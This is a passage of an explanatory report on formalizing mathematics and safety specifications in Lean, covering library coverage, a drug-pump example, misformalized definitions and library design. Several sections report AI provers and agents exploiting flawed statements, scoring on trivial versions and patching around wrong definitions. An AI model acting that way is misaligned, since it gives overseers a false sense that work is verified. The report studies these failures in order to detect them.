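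Working time would be a better measure, but few projects record it. The formalization in *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) took half a week per page. For *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem* (2007), Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues first had to build up number theory and methods for estimating functions in Isabelle. Towards the end, Avigad could formalize about a page of the textbook per eight-hour day. By then he had a better library, but also much more practice.

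Carneiro's comparison is the closest to a controlled one, because he worked from the same 37 textbook pages as Avigad's team. He needed five weeks, and he estimates that they needed twelve. But the later project was slower for Dirichlet's theorem, which says that certain sequences contain infinitely many primes. Carneiro took two weeks in 2016, while John Harrison took five days in 2010 using another system, HOL Light. Carneiro warns against reading much into these numbers, since the systems and people differed. He also chose a longer proof of the prime number theorem, because the standard proof needs complex analysis that he did not have available. A missing library can therefore change which proof people attempt, and comparing hours per page would not detect that.

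None of these timings involves Mathlib, and AI now makes historical comparisons even harder. The speed of the three-week formalization of the prime number theorem mentioned earlier may be due mostly to the AI agent. The Liquid Tensor figures are good evidence that Mathlib saves some projects a lot of writing, but we have no comparable evidence that the saving per page has grown with the library. We could test this by giving the same AI prover the same textbook pages with an old and a new version of Mathlib, keeping tactics and budget fixed.

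## Checking whether a safety specification is covered by existing libraries

Before proving anything, a team verifying a system can check coverage, which is how much of what the task needs, in concepts and lemmas, a library already has. The team then knows which parts a weaker prover can start on immediately and which parts need concepts or lemmas added to the library first.

### Four questions about each concept

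The team starts by listing every concept in the specification and the world model, including concepts hidden inside others. A limit on the average level of a drug, for example, involves either an integral over time or an expected value over patients, depending on which average the team means. The team then asks four questions about each concept:

1. Does a library define it, in a form general enough for this system?
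2. Does the library contain the basic lemmas about it?
3. Can a tactic handle the routine goals it produces?
4. Does the definition work together with the others on the list?

A search engine helps with the first two questions, but a failed search doesn't prove that something is missing. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) presents a Mathlib search engine that ranks the right result in the top ten for 89 percent of 810 short test queries and in the top hundred for 97 percent.

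A strong model can draft the list. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) describes Theo, a system of AI agents that formalizes research papers. Before Theo states a paper's main theorem, it lists the concepts that Mathlib lacks and defines them one at a time, starting with those that others depend on. Theo needed three new definitions for one combinatorics paper and eleven for a paper about recovering a sequence from copies with random deletions.

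The second question is easy to neglect. If a library defines a concept but has no lemmas about it, the prover has to derive every elementary fact about it. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) cites Terence Tao's experience of formalizing the proof of Marton's conjecture. Tao found the mathematically interesting parts fairly easy, while the "obvious" technical steps took longest, especially those about independent random variables.

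*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how much unfamiliar definitions hold provers back. It took 150 exercises from the Lean version of Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many concepts from scratch, and restated them with Mathlib's definitions. With 128 attempts per exercise, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialized Lean prover, solved 109 exercises in the Mathlib version and 74 in Tao's. Over five tests of specialized provers, the success rate averaged 26 percentage points lower on Tao's version, and for three general-purpose frontier models it was 13 to 23 points lower. Missing lemmas may explain some of this, because Tao's version came with only the material needed to state each exercise, while the other came with all of Mathlib. Either way, when Mathlib already has a concept, a team is better off using it than writing its own version.

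### A drug-dosing controller

Suppose a pump infuses a drug at a rate of u milligrams an hour, and the patient's body removes a fraction k of the drug per hour. The amount x in the body then follows the differential equation

dx/dt = u − kx

Every minute, the controller reads a sensor, calculates a new rate and keeps that rate until the next reading. It calculates in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use for fractions. Patients clear the drug at different speeds, so k is random. The specification is that the chance of x ever exceeding 100 mg is at most 1 in 1,000.

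The pump and patient form a hybrid system, in which continuous change alternates with discrete decisions. To prove the specification, we need a reachability argument showing that no sequence of readings and decisions leads to an unsafe state.

The argument is short for a model this simple. Suppose at least 999 patients in 1,000 have k ≥ 0.1, and the controller never infuses more than 10 mg an hour. Between readings, x moves steadily towards u/k, which for these patients is at most 10/0.1 = 100 mg. So if one of them starts at or below 100 mg, x is still at or below 100 mg at the next reading and, by induction, at every later one, whatever the sensor reports. But if rounding let the pump run at 10.01 mg an hour, x would approach 100.1 mg in a patient with k = 0.1. The rate limit therefore needs a safety margin, and somebody has to prove that the margin is larger than the rounding error.

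The table shows the four questions applied to a proof in Lean. Its entries describe long-established parts of the libraries, but a team would need to check them against the versions it uses.

| Concept | Definition | Basic lemmas | Automation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | In Mathlib | Existence, uniqueness and growth bounds in Mathlib | Mathlib's simplifier can help check a proposed solution by differentiating it | Good |
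| Random patients | In Mathlib | Mostly in Mathlib, with small gaps | Tactics prove many routine side conditions | Good |
| Reachability | Mathlib defines repeated steps, and the team defines one step of the pump | Induction is enough here | Arithmetic tactics handle the inequalities | Good for this model |
| Floating-point rounding | Libraries in Rocq and Isabelle | In the same libraries | Rocq users can call Gappa, a tool that bounds rounding errors | Poor |

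Rounding is the largest gap. Lean's designers made its built-in floating-point type for running programs and left it opaque to the kernel, so users cannot derive the result of a floating-point calculation within a proof. Rocq has had a mature floating-point library, Flocq, for many years, but Lean proofs cannot use Rocq theorems. The team could look for a Lean library that defines rounding explicitly, write one, or assume a bound on the rounding error and state that assumption.

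The gaps in probability and differential equations are much smaller. Mathlib already had Grönwall's bound, which limits how far approximate solutions of a differential equation can drift apart. Liu and colleagues added a missing lemma that this bound grows with time. They also added one about probability kernels, which describe random outcomes that depend on a system's state and could model the sensor's errors. A weaker prover might use all its compute trying to fill one of these gaps, even though a person writing the proof on paper would hardly notice it.

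In a more realistic model, the drug also passes into other tissue and back, so the short argument above no longer applies directly. KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, would then be a strong candidate. Its users can state that every run of a controller keeps a patient in a safe region, and can often prove this without solving the differential equations. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs also has a large collection on differential equations, including verified programs that compute bounds on their solutions. With either system, the team would have to do the whole proof there or trust a translation into Lean.

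The claim that 999 patients in 1,000 have k ≥ 0.1 has to come from clinical data, not from a library, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those data.

### Libraries outside pure mathematics

Most of the Lean libraries that could fill such gaps are new. In the timeline in *About*, Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, dates the announcement of CSLib (the computer science library described earlier) to August 2025. TorchLean, which connects Lean to the neural-network software PyTorch, followed in May 2026. StatLib, for mathematical statistics, and EconLib, a library of economic theory from the company Axiom, came in June. Bob DyLean, a framework for analysing cryptographic protocols, became open source in July.

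Several of these libraries could matter to a dosing pump. StatLib might help a team reason about estimates of k from patient data, Bob DyLean targets the kind of protocol that would protect commands sent to the pump over a hospital network, and TorchLean would be relevant if the controller were a neural network. PhysLean, a physics library that began with high-energy physics, is less relevant. The team would need to ask all four questions again for these libraries, because a launch date doesn't show how much a library covers and a library outside Mathlib may define the same concepts differently.

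The library and models of pharmaceutical supply chains mentioned earlier, produced by Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, are closer to medicine. But they describe how medicines reach patients, not what a drug does in the body, so they wouldn't supply the pump's world model. The programme has shifted towards tools for AI agents, so its users should probably expect help with building world models more than a large stock of finished ones.

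### How provers do beyond Mathlib

Benchmarks in advanced algebra and applied mathematics suggest what happens when a task goes beyond the library. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces two sets of 100 algebra problems, FATE-H at the level of honours or graduate exams and FATE-X at the level of PhD qualifying exams or above. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra solved 73 percent of the FATE-H problems they received and 21 percent of the FATE-X problems, working in ordinary mathematical language with an average of half an hour per problem. The best models at the time, with 64 attempts at each problem, proved 3 percent of FATE-H in Lean and none of FATE-X. By December 2025, ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) had reached 80 percent on FATE-H and 33 percent on FATE-X.

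These scores don't show that provers can cope with missing definitions. Thirty-eight of the 100 FATE-X problems use concepts that Mathlib lacked, such as Gorenstein rings. The benchmark supplies the definitions, an average of 2.4 for each of these problems, and the prover has to work out the lemmas. The other 62 need no new definitions, so all 33 problems that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved could be among them.

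Applied mathematics is closer to what a safety specification needs. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBER, a set of 200 problems divided equally among optimization, convex analysis, numerical algebra and high-dimensional probability. Many of the problems require a model to construct an answer and then prove it correct, as a controller's designer must. For instance, the model may have to give a formula for the point where a quadratic function is smallest, and it gets no credit for proving only that such a point exists. The best models solved 6 percent of the problems in 16 attempts each, and no model solved any of the 100 hard ones.

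AMBER's low scores are weak evidence about coverage, because the models had to write complete answers without trying them out in Lean. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 problems from advanced mathematics when it could use Lean and revise its work, but only 6 when it had to answer once without tools. In a sample of 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1 on AMBER, 47 percent came from citing theorems or definitions that don't exist. Some of these errors may reflect real gaps in Mathlib, but in other cases the model may have got the name of an existing lemma wrong.

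*CAM-Bench* (2026) tests provers on optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. Provers that worked as agents, with feedback, did better than those that wrote whole proofs at once, but they still left many problems unsolved.

### Mining the missing everyday lemmas

Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 look for gaps in Mathlib instead of waiting for users to run into them. The model read 109 files and proposed 9,148 lemmas that mathematicians would take for granted but that seemed to be missing. It then rejected about a third as false and repaired the Lean code of the rest. After the researchers removed statements that a standard tactic could prove immediately, 4,028 remained.

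Seven models, counting two settings of GPT-5.1 separately, tried to prove the lemmas without searching Mathlib and with at most two rounds of corrections. The best model proved 19 percent. Together they proved 1,506 lemmas, or 37 percent, so different models were good at different things. Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained on Mathlib, beat GPT-5.1 on foundational subjects (27 percent to 22) but did much worse on abstract ones (8 percent to 19). In applied subjects such as advanced probability and convex analysis, the models together proved only 27 percent, compared with 47 percent in foundational subjects. Safety specifications will probably need much of this applied material.

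Most of the unproved statements are probably true. Experts who could search Mathlib and use AI proved 107 of a sample of 138. The rest were usually missing a condition, such as that a function has a finite integral. The whole process cost about $700 in paid model use, or 46 cents per proved lemma.

That price doesn't include preparing the lemmas for a library. Liu and colleagues tidied up six and submitted them to Mathlib, whose maintainers accepted three and rejected one as redundant. The researchers did not pursue the other two. They also haven't tested whether a prover does better with the new lemmas, so the project shows that small gaps are cheap to fill but not how much filling them helps.

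### Whether new specifications need new concepts

If new specifications mostly recombine known concepts, a good general library will cover much of the next system too. The pump's specification fits this pattern, except for rounding and the definition of its control loop. Every project will need experts again, however, if each new domain requires its own definitions and weaker provers can't supply them.

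AutoformBench offers better evidence, because Arnal and colleagues measured both what the problems needed and what the models added. They chose 341 problems from 24 advanced mathematical sources to go beyond what Mathlib covers directly while staying close enough for models to make progress. Human experts wrote each statement and the definitions it required. The models had a budget of $200 per problem to find a proof and could add their own lemmas and definitions.

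GPT-6 Astra solved 281 problems. In the typical statement of a solved problem, 65 percent of the terms came from Mathlib, and the experts had added only five declarations, in 22 lines. The typical proof had 300 lines, with 20 new lemmas and three new definitions. Across all of Astra's proofs, 94 percent of the code was supporting material. So even for problems chosen to lie outside Mathlib's direct coverage, most of the vocabulary already existed, but Astra had to write most of the supporting theory.

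Cheaper models could build a surprising amount of that theory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, designed to be inexpensive to run, solved 180 problems for about $4,000 in total, including its failures, or $22 per solved problem. This is strong evidence that a weaker prover can sometimes succeed even when a library lacks the theory it needs. But Astra was the only model to solve another 66 problems. The longer Astra's proof, the fewer other models tended to solve the problem. On tensor categories, a branch of algebra, Astra solved all 13 problems and no other model solved more than five. For such subjects, a team would do better to have a strong model or an expert build the supporting lemmas first. It is still unknown whether one set of lemmas would then help with several problems, because AutoformBench puts each problem in a separate workspace.

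The kernel can't catch a misformalized definition in the statement itself. GPT-5.1 had web search and an automatic equivalence check when it translated Tao's exercises into Mathlib's terms, but human reviewers still found 33 mistakes, many of them subtle, in the 150 translations. Theo's developers also had experts check its formal statements against the original papers. So a team has to plan for expert review even if a new domain needs only a few new definitions.

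## Writing definitions that say what is meant

A misformalized definition can pass every check in Lean, and whatever people or AI models then prove about it will be valid but may be worthless. The harm is greater in a library, because hundreds of authors may build on a definition that none of them has read closely.

### What a reliable checker leaves open

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) asks whether mathematicians can rely on Lean. One worry is that Lean is founded on type theory, while most mathematicians are used to set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Anyone who trusts set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's foundations.

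Bugs in the kernel are a separate and shrinking worry. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The new kernel can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

None of this helps if the formal statement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a tempting but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c and any n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failed attempts would eventually reveal the mistake.

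A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one when formalizing Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with such a subtraction, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof of this flawed statement passed all six kernel checks.

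### A failure rate for a system nobody tested

Suppose a specification says that failures divided by trials must be at most 0.001. A direct translation into Lean is:

```lean
def MeetsTarget (failures trials : ℕ) : Prop :=
  (failures : ℝ) / trials ≤ 1 / 1000
```

Division in Lean has to return a number whatever the inputs, and by convention x / 0 = 0. A system with no trials therefore has a failure rate of 0 and meets the target. Now suppose other people add two lemmas to the library:

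```lean
theorem no_failures (n : ℕ) : MeetsTarget 0 n := by
  norm_num [MeetsTarget]

theorem two_parts {f₁ t₁ f₂ t₂ : ℕ}
    (h₁ : MeetsTarget f₁ t₁) (h₂ : MeetsTarget f₂ t₂) :
    (f₁ : ℝ) / t₁ + (f₂ : ℝ) / t₂ ≤ 2 / 1000 := by
  unfold MeetsTarget at h₁ h₂
  linarith
```

Under the lemma `no_failures`, a system with no recorded failures meets the target. Under `two_parts`, if both parts of a two-part machine meet the target, their failure rates add up to at most 0.002. Both lemmas look reasonable and have valid proofs, but if we set n to 0 in `no_failures` and use the result for both parts in `two_parts`, we get a certified limit for a machine whose parts nobody has ever tested. A weaker prover searching the library for such a limit could easily find this proof, since it takes only one line.

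The corrected definition requires at least one trial:

```lean
def MeetsTarget (failures trials : ℕ) : Prop :=
  0 < trials ∧ (failures : ℝ) / trials ≤ 1 / 1000
```

`no_failures` now compiles only after its author adds the condition that n is positive. The statement of `two_parts` can stay as it is, but it no longer applies to untested parts.

The new definition still accepts a system that has passed a single trial. If the specification was supposed to provide evidence that the true failure rate is below 0.001, one trial is far too few. We would need 2,995 independent trials with no failures for 95 percent confidence. The original sentence didn't include a confidence level, so an engineer has to decide what the requirement should be.

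### How many results one faulty definition can reach

To find everything a faulty definition might affect, we follow the dependency graph from the definition to the declarations that cite it, then to the declarations that cite those, and so on. If three declarations cite the definition and three new ones cite each declaration we find, the fault could reach a total of 3 declarations after one step, 12 after two and 120 after four. Some definitions in Mathlib have far more than three direct citations. For example, nearly 9 percent of the declarations in Li and colleagues' graph directly cite the real numbers. A fault in a specialized definition that nothing cites can't affect any other declaration.

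Counting everything downstream of a faulty definition overstates the damage, though. If a theorem's proof uses the definition but its statement doesn't depend on it, the theorem is still true and still means what it appears to mean. Many of Mathlib's dependencies appear only in proofs, so many paths in the graph are harmless.

A reviewer can follow the same graph backwards, starting with the theorem's statement and reading the definitions it mentions, then the definitions those mention. The amount of reading has little to do with the length of the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to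 have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional groups that fit into no general family.

According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a definition on the list described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. The proof is therefore good evidence against that kind of mistake. But it isn't evidence against a definition loose enough to let in extra groups, which would only have made the theorem easier to prove.

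### Documented cases

Mathlib's definitions get careful expert review, and the best-documented mistakes are in work built on top of it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal statements, many of them open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection. In 48 percent of these, the formalizer misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35 percent came from unexpected details of how Lean represents mathematics, such as including 0 in the natural numbers.

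One faulty definition was of polynomial growth. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of elements reachable from the identity in n steps is at most C·nᵈ for every n ≥ 1. The faulty version also required this at n = 0, where one element is reachable but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. This forced d to be 0, so only finite groups satisfied the definition, and even the integers did not. Gromov's famous theorem on the structure of groups with polynomial growth would have been an easy fact about finite groups under this definition.

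The collection's version of Erdős Problem 274 was wrong because the formalizer used a library concept whose name suggested something else. The problem asks about splitting a group into pieces that together contain every element, but Mathlib's `Partition`, when used with subgroups, only requires the pieces to generate the whole group. For instance, the even numbers and the multiples of 3 generate all the integers, but neither set contains 1. *AIProver* (2026), which presents an AI system for formalizing research, guards against this mistake by instructing the model to look up what a library concept means before using it.

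Provers sometimes appear to solve an open problem by exploiting a flaw in its formal statement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft formal statement of Erdős Problem 918, about colouring infinite graphs. The flaw came from the literature, where one of Erdős's papers says that certain subgraphs need at most a given number of colours and another says exactly that number. The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 mistakenly included an extra assumption, but the AI proof obtained by the mathematician Boris Alexeev happened not to use it.

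Mistakes in test problems can also distort provers' scores. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the prose and Lean versions of all 488 problems in miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems. They then had one AI model translate the problems into Lean and another prove them. The best pair of models succeeded on 77.5 percent of the test problems, but on only 49.2 percent once the researchers stopped counting proofs of heavily simplified versions.

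*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a worse case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One condition was meant to require that N be the smallest period of a sequence, and it was written to require that no number smaller than N be a period. But every sequence trivially repeats with period 0, so nothing could satisfy the condition, and a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

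The AI-written collections of 2026 have produced mismatches on a larger scale. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls them industrial pollution of mathematics. Some of the papers came with Lean code, but as Xena points out, the code doesn't always state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. On Mastodon, the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) writes that they believe the Lean code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

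*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's prose and Lean proofs that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The two proofs don't correspond, so the Lean proof is not evidence that the prose proof is correct. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because OpenAI proved a statement taken from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this worst-case result doesn't measure how often AI models mistranslate ordinary papers.

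In December, Google DeepMind published Lean versions of about 28,000 papers. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), 1,109 of them have a key result recorded as refuted. Some of these refutations point to real gaps in the papers. One paper assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum, and the AI model Gemini 4 supplied a function that approaches 0 without reaching it. In other cases, Gemini may have misstated the theorem and refuted its own version. The collection's website, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, warns that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful.

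The table gives the error counts from reviews of whole collections, including the translated textbook exercises described earlier.

| Collection | Reviewer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 488 problems | Ospanov and colleagues | Prose and Lean differ in more than half, and 16 problems are unprovable |
| A fixed set of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures | *Formal Conjectures* | At least 14 are unfaithful, of which 4 are unprovable and 3 too weak |
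| 150 exercises translated by GPT-5.1 | Taylor and colleagues | 33 mistakes |
| 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code | Xena | About 38 lack the paper's main theorem |

The reviewers counted different things, so the rates aren't comparable. But even the lowest rate is above 10 percent, which is far too high for definitions that other people will build on.

### Checks and what they miss

An author can start by proving that the definition accepts a few examples and rejects a few non-examples. The author needs to choose these cases carefully. The faulty `MeetsTarget` correctly accepts 5 failures in 10,000 trials and rejects 50, and only a test with no trials reveals the problem. The faulty definition of polynomial growth correctly excludes groups that grow exponentially, but a test with the integers would have exposed the error. Extreme cases, such as zero and the empty set, are usually the most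 informative. Tests and basic lemmas make up 36 percent of the statements in Formal Conjectures.

Proving an expected consequence goes further. If two batches of trials each meet the target, the combined results should meet it too. With the faulty definition, 5 failures in 0 trials would pass, and so would 0 failures in 1 trial, but together they make 5 failures in 1 trial. The proof therefore fails, which should prompt someone to check the definition. But the author can also make the proof work by assuming that failures never outnumber trials, which is sensible but hides the fault.

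A second definition can help in the same way. We could require that 1,000 times the number of failures be at most the number of trials, and try to prove that this is equivalent to `MeetsTarget`. The two definitions disagree about 5 failures in 0 trials, but both wrongly accept 0 failures in 0 trials, which is the mistake that matters. The check works better when different people write the definitions. In a LessWrong discussion of *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a commenter had independently formalized a conjecture that an AI model later proved. With a little connecting code, the AI's proof also proved the commenter's version.

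AI developers often check a formal statement by having a model translate it back into prose and judge whether it matches the original. Ospanov and colleagues compared such a judge with human experts on formal translations by a model called Herald. With one attempt per test problem, the AI judge accepted a translation for 49.6 percent of problems and the humans for 55.3 percent. With 128 attempts, the judge's figure rose to 97.5 percent but the humans' only to 62.7 percent. The extra attempts probably gave the judge more chances to approve a bad translation. A pipeline that retries until an AI judge accepts a translation is therefore much less reliable than the judge's acceptance rate suggests.

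Programs can catch some faults without information about what the author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote one that flags any division where it can't prove that the divisor is nonzero, which should catch `MeetsTarget`. Their checkers raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems in overlapping versions of five benchmarks, and certified the fault for 398 of them, for instance with a counterexample. But such programs can't detect that a condition from the original text is missing. Provers can also look for faults by trying to prove and disprove each statement, as AlphaProof regularly does for Formal Conjectures, but they will miss a wrong statement that is too hard for them to prove or disprove.

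Expert reading is the only check that compares the formal statement directly with what people meant, but experts miss errors too. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, and the later audit still found the 14 unfaithful statements. Suitable readers are also scarce. In a January discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), Tomas Skrivan judged one repository's Navier–Stokes statement poorly done, but said it was the only problem there he could reasonably check. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, recommend that mathematicians learn to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised by having an AI model produce a correct statement and a subtly wrong one, then trying to tell which was which.

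Tracing tools help experts read more efficiently. Google DeepMind's site lets readers click through from a statement to the definitions behind it. HumanLean, a tool from a team at ETH Zurich, traces assumptions and looks for differences between prose and Lean. A trace shows experts which definitions to read, but they still have to decide whether those definitions are right.

### Whether reuse exposes bad definitions

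DeMillo and Lipton argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read, criticized and generalized it, and used it in their own work. If so, definitions that many people use should be more trustworthy. But heavy use could also entrench a bad definition, because changing it would break the work that depends on it.

How soon people notice a faulty definition depends on the kind of fault. A definition that accepts too little, like the one for polynomial growth, causes trouble as soon as someone tries to prove that an ordinary example satisfies it. A definition that accepts too much makes such proofs easier, so people notice the fault only when they assume that the definition holds and try to derive something that should follow, as with the combined batches of trials.

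Even then, the people or models involved may work around the problem. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu et al., 2026) describes how AI agents turned a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. One rule in the book lets us conclude that a statement holds for everything if it holds for an arbitrary y. The agents left out the condition that y be arbitrary, so their version would have let us conclude that all numbers are even because one of them is. Every attempt to prove a later theorem failed, and the agents couldn't tell whether the theorem was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert found the missing condition by tracing the theorem's dependencies.

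Reuse did expose that fault, but Feng and colleagues report that agents inheriting a wrong statement often patched around it, and other agents then built on the patches. Experts had to undo whole chains of work. They spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30 percent of its major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Researchers had also used miniF2F heavily since 2022, yet hundreds of its statements still needed correction in 2025. Its users were mostly trying to prove the problems rather than derive anything from them, so a statement that was too easy just raised their scores.

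A safety specification is usually the last thing a team proves, so, much like a miniF2F problem, it has no later proofs that rely on it. A specification that accepts too much could therefore go unnoticed however often people reuse it. Teams can compensate by deliberately deriving consequences from the specification, and by having experts read it and every definition it depends on before anyone starts proving things about it.

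## Organizing a library so that automation can use it

A definition can mean what its author intended and still be of little use to a prover, for instance because no tactic recognizes it or because its lemmas cover slightly different cases from the ones the prover needs. Whether automation can find and apply a library's contents depends on a few design choices, each with drawbacks.

### General statements and special cases

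A lemma about every commutative ring (a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication that obey the usual rules) applies to the integers, the real numbers and polynomials. If the library had a separate lemma for each ring instead, a prover would have more lemmas to search through and would find none for a ring that nobody had anticipated.

*CircuitProver* (2026), an AI agent that verifies hardware, generalizes each theorem before storing it. It removes signal names and assumptions specific to one circuit and restates the rest with symbolic parameters. From its proof about a carry-skip adder, which adds numbers in blocks, it kept a theorem that the whole sum is correct if each block is correct.

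General statements can be harder to apply. Taylor and colleagues give an example from calculus, the squeeze theorem: if g lies between f and h, and f and h both have the limit L, then so does g. Tao's textbook defines limits with the usual ε and δ, while Mathlib uses filters, a more abstract notion that covers many kinds of limit. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the textbook version in 2 of 128 attempts and the Mathlib version in none. That difference could be chance, but the concrete definition is plausibly easier for a weak model to use.

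A library can also be too general. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) presents a system that extracts reusable lemmas from AI-written proofs, and warns that the system may reject useful problem-specific lemmas if its standard for generality is too strict. *CausalSmith* (2026), an AI framework for causal inference research, has a sensible rule that the assumptions of a lemma in its library should be ones a later proof is likely to have available.

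### One preferred form for each expression

Lean's simplifier, the tactic `simp`, rewrites expressions using lemmas that authors have marked for it. It replaces anything matching a lemma's left side with the right side until no more lemmas apply. The resulting expression is in simp-normal form. For example, the lemma `zero_add` is 0 + x = x, so `simp` turns 0 + (0 + x) into x.

`simp` compares expressions by how they are written, so a library should write the same thing the same way everywhere. Lean defines `a > b` as `b < a`, but `simp` doesn't match one with the other. Mathlib therefore states its theorems with `<`.

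The marked lemmas also have to work together. Suppose an author marks the lemma f(0 + x) = g(x). `simp` works from the inside out, so it changes 0 + x to x before it considers f, and it can't use the lemma even though the lemma is true. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) reports more than a hundred lemmas with this fault in Mathlib. Some had worked in their own files until a later file added another simplification. Worse, if authors mark both a = b and b = a, `simp` loops. Authors therefore have to coordinate their preferred forms, because a new simplification lemma can affect proofs anywhere in the library.

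Language models are sensitive to how a problem is stated, too. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 488 miniF2F problems in several equivalent ways, with a Lean proof of each equivalence. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 78.4 percent of the validation problems as originally written but 71.1 percent after a random rewriting. On the test problems, the rate fell only from 61.7 to 59.7 percent.

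The familiar form isn't always the easiest, however. The model solved some rewritten problems in all 16 attempts after failing the original versions in all 64. Dividing 64 attempts per test problem among eight rewritings raised the success rate from 66.8 to 68.8 percent. A library should still have one preferred form so that its lemmas work together, but a stuck prover may benefit from trying others.

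### Names and docstrings

Many names in Mathlib describe what a lemma states. Since `zero_add` is 0 + x = x, a model can guess that `add_zero` is x + 0 = x without looking it up. But a generalized lemma may need a new name, and renaming breaks proofs that use the old one.

*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested how much names matter. It took 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from scratch, and replaced the names of the theorems and definitions with increasingly random strings. All five models became slower. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved significantly fewer theorems, while DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not. But each prompt included all the earlier theorems, so the models never had to search for a lemma among hundreds of thousands, a task in which names presumably matter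 more.

*ALIAS* (2026) found that renaming had a modest effect in TLA+, a language for specifying computer systems. It lowered one Qwen model's correctness on unseen tasks by 4.9 percentage points. Opus 4.8's correctness fell by about a third, but much of that drop came from a grading method that required random names the model could not have predicted.

A docstring is a short explanation in ordinary language, attached to a definition or theorem. Mathlib requires one for every definition but not for every theorem. van Doorn and colleagues argue that a theorem's statement already contains everything that later proofs can use, and that documenting thousands of simple lemmas isn't worth the effort. Their argument is weaker when a model searches in ordinary language. *CausalSmith* has an AI write docstrings partly because its search index uses them. Writing them with AI takes little effort, but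 the kernel can't check them, so a wrong or outdated docstring could mislead a prover.

### Type classes

A type class is a kind of structure, such as a ring, that Lean can look up automatically. Somebody proves once that the integers form a commutative ring and registers the proof as an instance. After that, nobody has to mention it:

```lean
theorem diff_squares {R : Type*} [CommRing R] (a b : R) :
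    (a + b) * (a - b) = a * a - b * b := by
  ring

example (x y : ℤ) : (x + y) * (x - y) = x * x - y * y :=
  diff_squares x y
```

The theorem holds in any commutative ring R. Because the ring structure is in square brackets, Lean finds it automatically by searching its instances when we apply the theorem to a specific ring, such as the integers.

Instances can also build on each other. For example, one instance makes pairs a commutative group if their first and second entries both come from commutative groups. To show that pairs of integers form a commutative group, Lean applies this instance and then looks up the one for the integers. Lean does this automatically, so a weak prover doesn't have to select a lemma.

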